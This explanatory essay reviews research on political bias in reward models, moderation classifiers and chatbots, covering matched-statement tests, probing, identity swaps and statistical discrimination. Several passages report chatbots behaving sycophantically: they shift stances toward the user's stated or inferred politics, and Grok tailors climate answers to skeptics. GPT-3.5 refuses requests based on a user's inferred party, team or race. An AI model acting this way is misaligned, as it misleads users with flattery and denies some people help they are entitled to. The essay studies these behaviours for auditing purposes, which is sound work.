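In 2024, Fulay and colleagues built TwinViews-13k, the first large set of such pairs. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, and told it to keep the two similar in style and length. They then ran every statement through several reward models and compared the average scores of the left-leaning and right-leaning statements.

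Some of the pairs match closely. On business regulation, the left-leaning statement is "Increase regulations on businesses to protect consumers and the environment" and the right-leaning one is "Reduce regulations on businesses to promote innovation and economic growth". Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found none mislabeled. They also had a small language model classify every statement. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal and the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements used the other side's vocabulary, such as one defending parents' "freedom to choose" among early education options.

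### Models trained on preferences and models trained on facts

The team first tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was wider in the larger models. But the three models differ in training data and method, so we can't conclude from this comparison that size causes the lean.

Preference labels can reflect the political views of the people who give them, so the researchers also trained reward models only on true and false statements. They used four sources: TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from language models; FEVER, claims drawn from Wikipedia; SciQ, science questions; and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that language models wrote for the study. A typical true statement is that the British Museum is in London. Each training example paired a correct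 answer with a wrong one.

The team started from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, in three sizes: 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size on each of four datasets, repeating each of the 12 combinations five times on different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12, left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size here too, and this is better evidence about the effect of size because the data stayed the same. However, the team updated every weight in the smallest model but trained far fewer weights for the other two.

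Eleven out of 12 is weaker confirmation than it sounds because the 12 results aren't independent. All the models come from the Pythia family and scored the same TwinViews statements, so a quirk of either would show up in every combination.

The researchers looked for two simple causes of the lean. One was political content in the supposedly neutral training data. They ran a keyword search, checked it by hand, and found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other datasets. One science question, for example, asked what was mainly to blame for recent global warming. They removed these examples before training, and the lean still appeared.

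The other possible cause was wording. If false statements in the training data contained "not" more often, and so did right-leaning statements, a reward model could learn to penalize the word and so develop a political lean. To test this, the team used the same facts to train a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that only counts sequences of up to three words. Its lean resembled that of the larger models on the machine-written facts, so wording may well explain the lean there. It did not clearly resemble theirs on the other three datasets. Short phrases are therefore unlikely to explain most of the lean, but the classifier can't detect broader features such as an academic tone.

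### The lean by topic

Fulay and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the lean on each topic. The regression gives an overall effect of a statement's political side, plus an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the score gap between left-leaning and right-leaning statements on that topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements score higher.

| Topic | Preference-trained models | Truth-trained models |
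|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. The addition matters because the paper's caption describes any topic with a positive adjustment as one where conservative statements score higher. For the preference-trained models, the adjustment for the death penalty is slightly positive (+0.03), but left-leaning statements still score much higher. Of the 15 topics in the regression, taxation is the only one where those models score right-leaning statements higher, and that gap is small compared with the standard errors. The truth-trained models score right-leaning statements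 higher on five topics, most clearly on the death penalty.

### Truth, association or wording

Most of these statements can't be true or false, so accuracy alone can't explain why the left-leaning ones score higher. MIT News' *Study*, the university's account of the research, quotes the left-leaning statement "The government should heavily subsidize health care." Two people could agree on every fact about costs and outcomes and still disagree about it, because one cares more about equal access and the other about low taxes. Since there is no correct answer, an auditor can't call either ranking an error, and measures such as the false positive rate don't apply. The right-leaning counterpart is that private markets are the best way to ensure affordable care. That is partly a factual claim, so the two statements aren't even of the same kind.

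The results by topic also fit the truth explanation badly. If the models were rewarding accuracy, the lean should be largest where one side's position conflicts most with the evidence, most likely on climate change. But in the models trained only on facts, the gap on climate is close to the overall average, while the gap on labor unions is more than three times as large. Whether workers should have stronger unions is mostly a question of values and interests. In the preference-trained models, the gap is largest on climate, but the gap on animal rights is almost the same size.

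*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) defends the lean differently, arguing that aligning a model with human values unavoidably produces it. The norms that developers train for, such as avoiding harm, may well overlap more with one side's values than with the other's. This could partly explain the lean in models trained on human preferences, but not in the truth-trained models, whose training data had no preference labels.

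A learned association seems more likely for those. In pretraining text, left-leaning positions may appear more often in accurate writing, such as science journalism. A reward model that then learns to favor true statements could also favor statements that resemble them. This would also fit the effect of size, since larger models pick up more associations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining may play a part, but they did not test this and leave the origin of the lean open.

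The pairs may also be flawed. On clean energy, the left-leaning statement says it will bring jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one says subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". On LGBTQ+ rights, the left-leaning statement supports equal treatment, while the right-leaning one says such rights "undermine traditional values". A model that rewards a positive tone would favor the left in both pairs. On taxes, the right-leaning statement may be the more positive one, which would fit the reversal there. GPT-3.5 had also been through alignment training, and it may have written one side's case better than the other's. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a systematic difference in style. Researchers could test for one by asking committed supporters of each side to write the statements, then rewriting every position in both a hopeful and a critical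 tone.

### A test with right answers

Using claims that can be checked would avoid part of this problem, as long as true and false ones are equally common on both sides. One topic might look like this.

| | Suits the left | Suits the right |
|---|---|---|
| True | The US has more gun deaths per person than Canada. | Most US gun deaths are suicides. |
| False | Most US gun deaths are murders. | The US has fewer gun deaths per person than Canada. |

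Both claims in the top row are true, so if the left-hand claim in such pairs regularly scores higher across many topics, truth can't be the reason. That inference fails when one side has a larger share of true claims. Suppose a reward model has no political lean and scores true claims 1.5 points higher than false ones. If 80% of the left's claims in the sample are true and 60% of the right's are, the left's claims will average 0.3 points higher. Equal shares remove this gap, and any gap that remains must come from the model's lean or the wording.

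Such a test would also make it possible to measure error rates again. An auditor could pair each true claim with a false one and count how often the model scores the true one higher. If the model ranks 90% of pairs correctly when the true claim favors the left but only 75% when it favors the right, that is a defect regardless of one's politics.

The design requires someone to decide which claims suit which side, perhaps by asking partisans, and it leaves out much of politics, which isn't about checkable facts. The balance is also artificial, so the test can't show how much of a score gap in real conversations comes from one side being wrong more often.

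### Whose opinions reward models reward

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with real people's opinions instead of with written pairs. Seven public reward models scored every answer choice for 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Elle converted each question's scores into percentages with a softmax, which extends the sigmoid to more than two options. Elle then measured how closely those percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

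How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. The match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a second dataset, which contained people's conversations with chatbots. But the rankings of which groups each model matched best were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models, and 0.83 for political parties. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked low.

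This result seems to conflict with the finding by Fulay and colleagues that one of the models, UltraRM, is the largest and most left-leaning of the three public models they tested. The two results can both be right. Suppose a question has two answers and a model scores the left-leaning one 0.2 points higher. The softmax turns this gap into probabilities of 55% and 45%. If 90% of liberals, 50% of moderates and 10% of conservatives choose the left-leaning answer, the model's match is 0.65 with liberals, 0.95 with moderates and 0.55 with conservatives. The model matches moderates best, but training a chatbot on its scores would still push the chatbot to the left. With a gap of 2 points, the same model would match liberals best. Elle did not test this explanation, but it would account for the poor match with people at the ends of the spectrum.

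Elle also tried to change the models' perspective by adding a description to the prompt, such as telling the model to answer as a member of a particular party. This made little difference, and most models matched a group better without the description. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

### When groups write about different things

Matched statements are also limited because real groups don't write about the same things. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tried to measure fairness without matching. They compared eight academic disciplines, including physics and economics, rather than political groups. They took 2,000 abstracts from each discipline and had eight reward models score each one as a response to a request to write an abstract for the paper's title. By their definition, a fair model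 gives every discipline the same average score.

All eight models failed, each showing statistically significant differences in scores for at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of disciplines. With 16,000 abstracts, however, even small differences are significant. The published test statistics imply that discipline accounts for between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

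Calling this unfair assumes that abstracts are equally good in every discipline. Song and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because experts wrote the abstracts, but experts in some fields may write clearer ones. Making the same assumption about posts by two parties' supporters would beg the question, because people disagree about whether those posts are equally good. The comparison also covers different prompts, so part of any gap in scores may come from offsets between prompts that training never determined.

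Their finding that the best reward models are also the fairest is doubtful for another reason. It rests on a measure that divides the largest gap between disciplines by the model's average score, but rewards have no natural zero. If two groups average 1 and 2, the measure gives 67%. Adding ten points to every score wouldn't change the model's choices, but it would reduce the measure to 9%. In the significance test, the model that ranked first for quality had the second-largest differences.

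A later audit suggests that averages can hide bias as well as exaggerate it. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models on social stereotypes, again not on politics. Leading models preferred sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred stereotypical sentences about gender and profession. These preferences averaged close to zero. A political audit could likewise report no overall lean for a model that favors the left on climate and the right on taxes.

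The results also depended heavily on the prompt. On one set of everyday moral judgments, a highly ranked model chose correctly 39% of the time when the prompt was a fixed question, and almost always when the prompt gave instructions. Repeating every political comparison with several prompts would show whether a political lean comes from the model or from the auditor's wording.

### What the base model brings

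If a lean comes from pretraining, reward models built on different language models should differ even when they learn from the same labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tests this most clearly. The researchers had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same data.

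The study used 54 versions of the questions. Half asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half asked for something bad, such as the worst. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the rankings reflect each family's values. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. They also appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to the same words before reward training.

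In the team's own training runs, which used the same data for both families, the gap narrowed early and then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It mostly closed with roughly 100,000 preference pairs. But a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much data. A pair of models another team trained with a different method still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

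These results don't measure party politics, but the study did include words from moral foundations theory, which links care and fairness mainly to liberals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity more to conservatives. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. The words each family ranked higher therefore seemed to mix liberal and conservative values, though the results for the negative questions were less clear.

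The result still matters for the truth-trained models, because all 12 started from Pythia. One of their training sets held only 4,000 statements, probably too few to override what Pythia had already learned. Researchers could check this directly by comparing the probabilities that the original Pythia models give to the left-leaning and right-leaning statements in TwinViews. A similar lean in those probabilities would suggest that it came from pretraining. Repeating the experiment with other model families would also help.

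### A partisan direction inside a chat model

All these studies looked only at outputs. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) looked inside a small Meta chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared it with its base model, the version before alignment training. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the author's party from the model's internal activations. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe ranks them correctly about 93% of the time. Its weights define a direction in activation space, with Republican-sounding text toward one end and Democratic-sounding text toward the other.

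Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, history or science. The base model's activations spread over a range of 1.75 along the partisan direction, compared with 0.40 after alignment training. The base model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice, while the chat model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

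The comparison needs some care because Tam trained the probe on the chat model and warns that the base model's positions along this direction don't reliably show partisanship. The chat model's positions can also mislead. Its activations sat slightly on the Republican side for almost every prompt, although its answers were balanced. Tam traced most of this offset to the tweets used in the analysis, and much of the rest to a feature for formal writing with numbered points, which was more common among Republicans in the sample.

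Finally, Tam pushed the activations toward particular features, such as anti-Biden rhetoric or progressive advocacy. The base model's text became partisan, while the chat model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves partisan information in place but cuts its connection to the output. "Cuts" is probably too strong, because in Tam's earlier work, pushing the chat model along the whole partisan direction did reverse its stances. A more cautious conclusion is that after alignment training, it takes a stronger push to make this information affect the text.

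Matched statements, such as those in TwinViews, also leave out the balanced answer. Tam argues that questionnaires make chat models look left-leaning partly because they force a choice between agreeing and disagreeing, while a model that can write freely gives both sides. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found another weakness in questionnaires. Six chat models leaned left by default but shifted strongly to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. TwinViews avoids this second weakness because nobody is asking a question. If a reward model scores a balanced answer above both partisan ones, training will mostly push a chatbot toward balance, and the gap between left and right will matter less. Adding a balanced third statement to each topic would show whether the reward model scores it highest.

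### How to show that a reward model uses partisan information

A reward model can contain information that doesn't affect its scores. For example, a model's activations might hold just two numbers, one for a response's quality and one for its political lean, which is +1 for left and −1 for right. A probe could read the lean perfectly whether or not the score depends on it. If the score is simply the quality, changing the lean doesn't affect the score. If the score is quality + 0.2 × lean, switching a response from right to left adds 0.4 points, enough to turn an even choice into roughly 60–40. A Neutral Mask study of a reward model would therefore not be enough to show bias, because any model that understands political text will contain partisan information.

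To show use, a researcher has to change the information and see whether the score moves. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, provides software for this kind of experiment on reward models. In a partisan version, the researcher would:

1. Run matched statements through the reward model, and take the difference between the average activations for the two sides as the partisan direction.
2. Add increasing amounts of that direction while the model scores a fixed text. If the score steadily rises or falls, the model is sensitive to it.
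3. Remove the direction while the model scores the matched statements, and measure how much of the gap between left and right disappears.
4. Repeat both steps with random directions of the same size and with directions for tone and formality, and check that the model still ranks non-political answers correctly.

The software already does the second step for concepts such as confidence and formality, and users can add their own concepts. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a version of the third step for formatting. Switching off the internal features that respond to Markdown, the code for headings and bold text, reduces the reward model's formatting bias without retraining.

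A reward model's last step is a weighted sum, so one can calculate exactly how much each internal component contributes to the score. This takes less computation than swapping the components' activations between a better and a worse response, but it did not reliably predict the effects of those swaps. When Nadaf compared the two, the correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in language models that use tools. The layers where errors were easiest to read were not necessarily the ones where an intervention changed the model's decisions. An auditor should therefore try several layers before concluding that a model ignores party.

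A positive result can also mislead. A large push can put the model in a state that no real text would produce, so the change in score is weak evidence about normal use. And if right-leaning statements in the pairs sound more negative, the "partisan" direction will also reflect tone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), again studying formatting, separates the total effect of changing a feature, which includes everything that changes along with it, from the controlled direct effect, which holds those other things fixed. A charge of political bias requires the direct effect, but the gap in TwinViews is closer to a total effect, since tone and content may change along with the political side.

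### Rewards with a visible political weight

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, build a reward out of readable parts, so they don't have to search for a hidden direction. They turned Anthropic's published principles for its chatbot Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum. Liberal argument and conservative argument are separate criteria, so anyone can look up how much weight each gets.

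The researchers raised the reward's weight on conservative argument and lowered its weight on liberal argument by the same amount. They used the new reward to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, and trained three chat models on those responses. As the weights changed, all three models moved to the right, including on topics left out of the training. At the extremes, the differences were comparable to those between existing chatbots. This is direct evidence that a partisan term in a reward changes what a chatbot writes, and it counts against the idea that an aligned model has to lean left. But the researchers chose the size of the term, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of an accidental slant in an ordinary reward model.

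Readable weights also depend on a language model to judge which responses are liberal, conservative or neutral. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three such judges on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced response. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, the average scores were 50, −62 and 15.5, respectively. The judges agreed closely, but they all placed the balanced response to the left of center. One response is a small sample, and it may really have leaned left a little. But if the judges were wrong, a developer who adjusted a chatbot until they scored it at zero would make it lean right.

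## Changing only the political identity

In an identity swap, the auditor changes only the political identity in a text and checks whether the score changes. Matched statements always leave some doubt about whether the two sides' texts are equally good, and a swap avoids this by using the same text for both. If "Democrats are selfish" gets a higher hate score than "Republicans are selfish", tone, topic and length can't be the reason, because they are the same in both.

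### How an identity swap works

A typical test has five steps:

1. Write templates with a blank for the group, such as "[group] are selfish".
2. Fill the blank with each party's name and leave everything else alone.
3. Score every version with the same model and settings.
4. For each template, subtract one party's score from the other's, then average the differences.
5. Apply the platform's threshold to every version and count how often the decision flips.

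The last two steps can give very different impressions. Here are invented hate scores for four sentences, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Sentence | About Democrats | About Republicans | Difference | Decision flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Group] are selfish | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 | Yes |
| [Group] are naive | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 | No |
| [Group] are vermin | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 | No |
| [Group] are liars | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 | Yes |

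The sentences score 0.075 higher on average when they name Democrats. The classifier still flags two sentences about each party, even though half of its decisions depend on which party the sentence names. An auditor who reports only one of these figures leaves out important information.

Scores also move a little when any word changes. An auditor can measure how much by swapping groups with no political meaning, such as gardeners and chess players. If swapping political parties moves the score no more than that, the difference is probably noise.

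The political identity being changed can belong to the target of the sentence or to the user, as when someone introduces themselves as a Republican before asking a question. A detail can also indicate party, such as a link to WinRed or its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue, in an otherwise identical email.

A reward model's raw scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If the party's name is in the prompt, the auditor therefore has to score the same two responses under both versions and compare the gaps between their scores, which cancels any offset between the prompts. Suppose a left-leaning answer scores 0.5 points above a right-leaning one when the user is a Democrat, and 0.3 points below it when the user is a Republican. Changing the party moves the gap by 0.8 points and lowers the predicted chance that a rater prefers the left-leaning answer from 62% to 43%.

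### Insulting Democrats and insulting Republicans

The best-known political swap is from early 2023, when *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) tested OpenAI's moderation system. It combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each group. On average, the sentences got higher hate scores when they were about liberals rather than conservatives, or Democrats rather than Republicans. The results were similar with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives.

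Rozado compared four party labels (Democrats, Democrat voters, Republicans and Republican voters) and found that the choice of label explained 2.4% of the variation in scores, which implies a modest average gap between the parties of at most about 0.3 standard deviations. The choice between "men" and "women" explained 7.8%. Most of the variation came from the adjectives and templates, which were the same for every group, so comparing each sentence with its swapped version would have measured the effect more precisely. The charts show average scores rather than how often swapping the label changed whether a sentence was flagged.

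Rozado ranked 78 groups by average score, and all the political labels were in the lower half. The left-leaning label ranked higher in all six mirrored pairs, such as "left-wingers" and "right-wingers". But "right-wing people" ranked above "leftists", and "conservatives" ranked above "Democrats". An auditor who chose a single label for each side could have found a gap in either direction. The consistent pattern across mirrored pairs is better evidence of a tilt than any one comparison.

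This tilt is hard to defend as policy. Under the current rule in OpenAI's *Create moderation*, attacks on a party count as harassment, not hate. If the same rule applied in 2023, insults to either party should have had low hate scores, and no rule would explain why one party's were higher.

OpenAI already knew that group names could distort its scores. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier version of the classifier that confidently labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful. It could also flag "all immigrants.", and they suggest this was because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. The classifier could therefore do well in training by reacting to the phrase and ignoring the rest of the sentence.

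As a remedy, the team added 69,000 of the template sentences described earlier. This raised the classifier's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that averages precision across thresholds and has a maximum of 1. But the templates contrast people with objects rather than one party with another. They train the classifier to recognize that an insult and a group name together can make a sentence hateful, not to treat Democrats and Republicans alike. Markov and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully remove the bias even for the groups they targeted.

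In a larger comparison, *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general language models. The groups include Democrats, Republicans, liberals, conservatives, independents and "MAGAs", each of which appears in 7,668 hostile sentences. The paper doesn't report the difference in scores between Democrats and Republicans, so it neither confirms nor overturns Rozado's result, but its data could be used to test that result on all seven systems.

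The systems disagreed widely about political targets. Hostile sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 in Mistral's moderation service and 0.417 in OpenAI's. Across all seven systems, attacks on ideological groups averaged 0.557, compared with 0.786 for racial groups. That difference may follow from hate policies that protect race but not ideology. A gap between two parties would be harder to explain this way.

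The study also shows why auditors should record decisions as well as scores. OpenAI's service appeared to flag everything above about 0.40, and Mistral's everything above about 0.63. The general language models had no fixed cut-off. They gave a score and a separate yes-or-no answer, and the score at which the answer changed to yes varied by group. For Mistral Large, that threshold was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people" and 0.5 for Asians. With such a model, two groups could have the same average score but different numbers of flags.

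### When the user's politics change

Swapping the user's political identity tests whether a chatbot treats people differently depending on their politics. The results are only indirect evidence about reward models, because a chatbot's behavior could also come from pretraining, written instructions or a separate filter.

An early example is *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, the 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 refused more often when a request clashed with the user's politics. Averaging the rates given earlier for conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning requests, GPT-3.5 refused conservatives 56% of the time and liberals 58%. It therefore treated the two groups about equally overall, although a user's politics changed the refusal rate for any particular request by around 30 points.

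The refusal rates are higher than ordinary users would have seen, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some test users and answered for others. The swap also changed more than a party label, because ChatGPT wrote five short biographies for each identity, and these could differ in other ways. To check this, the researchers compared separate sets of biographies for the same racial group. Refusals of political requests did not differ significantly between the sets, which makes it more likely that the political differences came from identity.

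Newer models still respond to the user's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick with 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans. The researchers added a short introduction, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and compared each model's answers with those of real survey respondents.

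| Stated identity of the user | Share of questions on which the answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

An introduction as a university researcher changed the share by at most five points, so introductions in general do not explain the large shift.

The researchers describe the shift as strongly lopsided. On a measure of distance between the models' answers and the public's, the average shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left. But models that start at 70–77% have much less room to move left than right. As a share of that room, the two shifts in the table are closer in size. Taking the middle of each range, the models moved a little over half of the way to 100% for the progressive user and about three-fifths of the way to zero for the conservative one.

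The version with no stated identity may not be neutral. When the researchers asked the models which answer the user wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time when no identity was stated, 87% when the user was described as a progressive Democrat, and 19% when the user was described as a conservative Republican. These results suggest that an auditor should compare the two partisan versions directly instead of treating the version with no identity as the middle, although the models' replies don't show how they reach their answers.

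In real conversations, people often reveal their politics through opinions without naming a party. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 scripted conversations. Over several messages, a simulated user revealed a view on a topic, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

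| System | Answers that took no position | Range of average scores across user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate, from few answers |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No answers to score |

Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it lays out both sides without endorsing either, so many of the "refusals" could be the balanced answers that developers want. This matters most for Claude, which took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Whether that favors conservatives depends on whether one thinks a chatbot should state a view on abortion at all.

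GPT-5.5's average shifted by similar amounts in both directions, from 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing to 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. The difference from the survey study may come from the newer model, the single topic, or the use of opinions instead of party labels.

On climate change, where there is a right answer, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.8 with strong skeptics. Every system adapted to users' views about pineapple on pizza, so the four with steadier answers on climate were able to adapt.

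Averages can also hide changes between versions. Grok 3 gave liberals answers in favor of legal abortion and conservatives answers against it. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with liberals but still agreed with conservatives. If refusals count as 5, the two versions average 5.1 and 4.7, so they look almost the same.

A model may respond differently to a party label than to a stated opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, giving each model the user's identity, an opinion, both or neither. Models that responded strongly to opinions did not necessarily respond strongly to identities, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. When a user supplied both, the models' answers generally shifted by less than the sum of the two separate shifts.

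Changing a user's stated opinion also tests fairness differently from changing only their party. If a user argues for a policy, some change in the chatbot's answer is reasonable because it is responding to the argument, but if the user gives only a party, any change relies on a guess about what that person thinks.

### What a swap can't show

A successful swap shows that changing certain words changes the score. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of averages, but it can still be misleading.

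Changing a group's name can change what a sentence means. "Democrats nominated Joe Biden in 2020" is true and "Republicans nominated Joe Biden in 2020" is false, so a credibility score should rate them differently. Praising white nationalists is also a different act from praising veterans, even in otherwise identical sentences, and a hate classifier could reasonably treat them differently. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral's moderation service scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99 for hate, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.02. Mainstream parties are closer to interchangeable, but not in every sentence or every country. In Australia, for instance, "Liberals" usually means members of the main center-right party.

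An auditor could ask supporters of both parties whether the two versions of each sentence are equally hostile, and keep only the pairs that both groups consider equal. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' scores with people's perceptions of hate speech.

Some swaps change more than political identity. In the study by Fu and colleagues, the identities come from a Pew Research Center typology and include demographic details. One describes a "predominantly non-Hispanic White, older Republican-aligned group". If the answer changes, the cause could be party, race, age or a combination of them. A bare party label leaves out the demographic details, though a model may still associate the label with a race or an age.

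A model whose scores stay the same when only the party is changed can still treat the parties differently, because it can react to style or topic. Suppose 20% of party A's harmless posts contain a particular slogan and none of party B's do. A classifier ignores party names but flags half of the harmless posts with the slogan. Changing the party in a set of template insults doesn't change its scores, but on real posts the slogan alone gives party A a false positive rate of 10%, compared with zero for party B.

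A test that swapped only "Democrat" and "Republican" would have missed GPT-3.5's reactions to indirect signs of political identity. In the 2024 study, some test users mentioned only the American football team they supported. The more Republican a team's fan base, the more GPT-3.5's refusals for those fans tended to resemble its refusals for conservatives, with a correlation of 0.42. GPT-3.5 also treated Black, female and younger users more like liberals.

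An auditor needs real posts with trustworthy labels to find differences in style or topic. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, show how such a test could work. They tested five moderation systems on labeled text related to nine identity groups, none of them political. For each group, they divided the false positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset, so a result of 2 means the system wrongly flags harmless text about that group twice as often as harmless text overall. Seven of the nine groups, all but straight people and Christians, had a higher rate of wrongful flags than other text. A political version could use posts by each party's supporters, but its results would be only as reliable as the labels marking which posts are harmless.

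### When identity really does predict something

Suppose a swap shows that a classifier gives the same post a higher score when the author belongs to party A. The developer might reply that party A's supporters break the rule more often, so the classifier is using a relevant fact. This is statistical discrimination, which means treating a person differently because of what is true of their group on average.

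The best case for allowing it starts with accuracy. Suppose 4% of party A's posts and 2% of party B's posts break a harassment rule, and both parties post equally often. A post arrives with ambiguous wording that is 24 times as common among violations as among harmless posts, whichever party wrote it. We can multiply the odds of a violation in each group by 24 to find the chance that this post is one:

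- Author from party A: 4/96 × 24 = 1, or a 50% chance.
- Author from party B: 2/98 × 24 = 0.49, or a 33% chance.
- Author's party unknown: 3/97 × 24 = 0.74, or a 43% chance.

With a threshold of 40%, a classifier that ignores party will flag the post whoever wrote it. Two-thirds of its flags on party B's supporters will be wrong. Those supporters could complain that they were flagged because of how party A's supporters behave, and that the platform had information that would have spared them. On this view, ignoring party changes which individuals are treated unfairly but doesn't avoid the unfairness.

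A defender can add that all prediction relies on generalizations. Even the wording of a message raises the classifier's score only because other people have used similar words to harass someone. If that is an acceptable basis for a flag, the defender can ask why the author's party is not one too.

The best reply is that authors choose their words but not what other members of their party do. In this example, half of party A's flagged authors wrote something harmless that would have stayed up if a supporter of party B had written it. They can't avoid the extra suspicion by behaving better, only by changing or hiding their politics. A standard example in legal philosophy is similar. If 501 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo got in without paying, any one of them probably didn't pay, but most people think it would be wrong for a court to hold a random spectator liable on that evidence alone.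 The figure doesn't show what that particular spectator did.

Party also differs from most other predictors because political freedom includes the freedom to join a party. Rozado objects to treating people differently by political affiliation, even though they partly choose it, and calls such treatment "deeply contrary to the values of liberal democracies" in most cases. Even if people may fairly bear the consequences of their choices, choosing a party isn't choosing to harass anyone, and a platform that treats party as a warning sign penalizes people for holding an opinion.

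The harm also falls mainly on people whose posts are unclear. If the wording were 1,000 times as common among violations as among harmless posts, the chance of a violation would be 98% for party A and 95% for party B, and party would hardly matter. Party matters mostly when the post itself leaves doubt, which is also when harmless authors are most likely to be wrongly flagged. A platform could often reduce that doubt in less objectionable ways, by reading the surrounding conversation or checking the author's own record of violations.

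The accuracy argument also depends on what the identity predicts. Some rules, such as a ban on calling people vermin, concern only what a post says. The post's text is enough to apply such a rule, so there is no good reason for the author's party to raise the score. The same is true of the group a post attacks, if the rule protects both parties equally. In OpenAI's training data, the phrase "all immigrants" predicted hateful examples, but that was no reason to flag the phrase when it appeared by itself.

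There is better reason to consider an author's political identity when it helps explain what a post means. A liberal who jokes about being a "libtard" is probably not insulting liberals, while a conservative who uses the word probably is. Here the author's politics help a moderator understand what this author did, rather than guess from what other people have done. But swapping the identity would produce a gap in scores either way, so the auditor has to read the individual sentences to tell which use of identity caused it.

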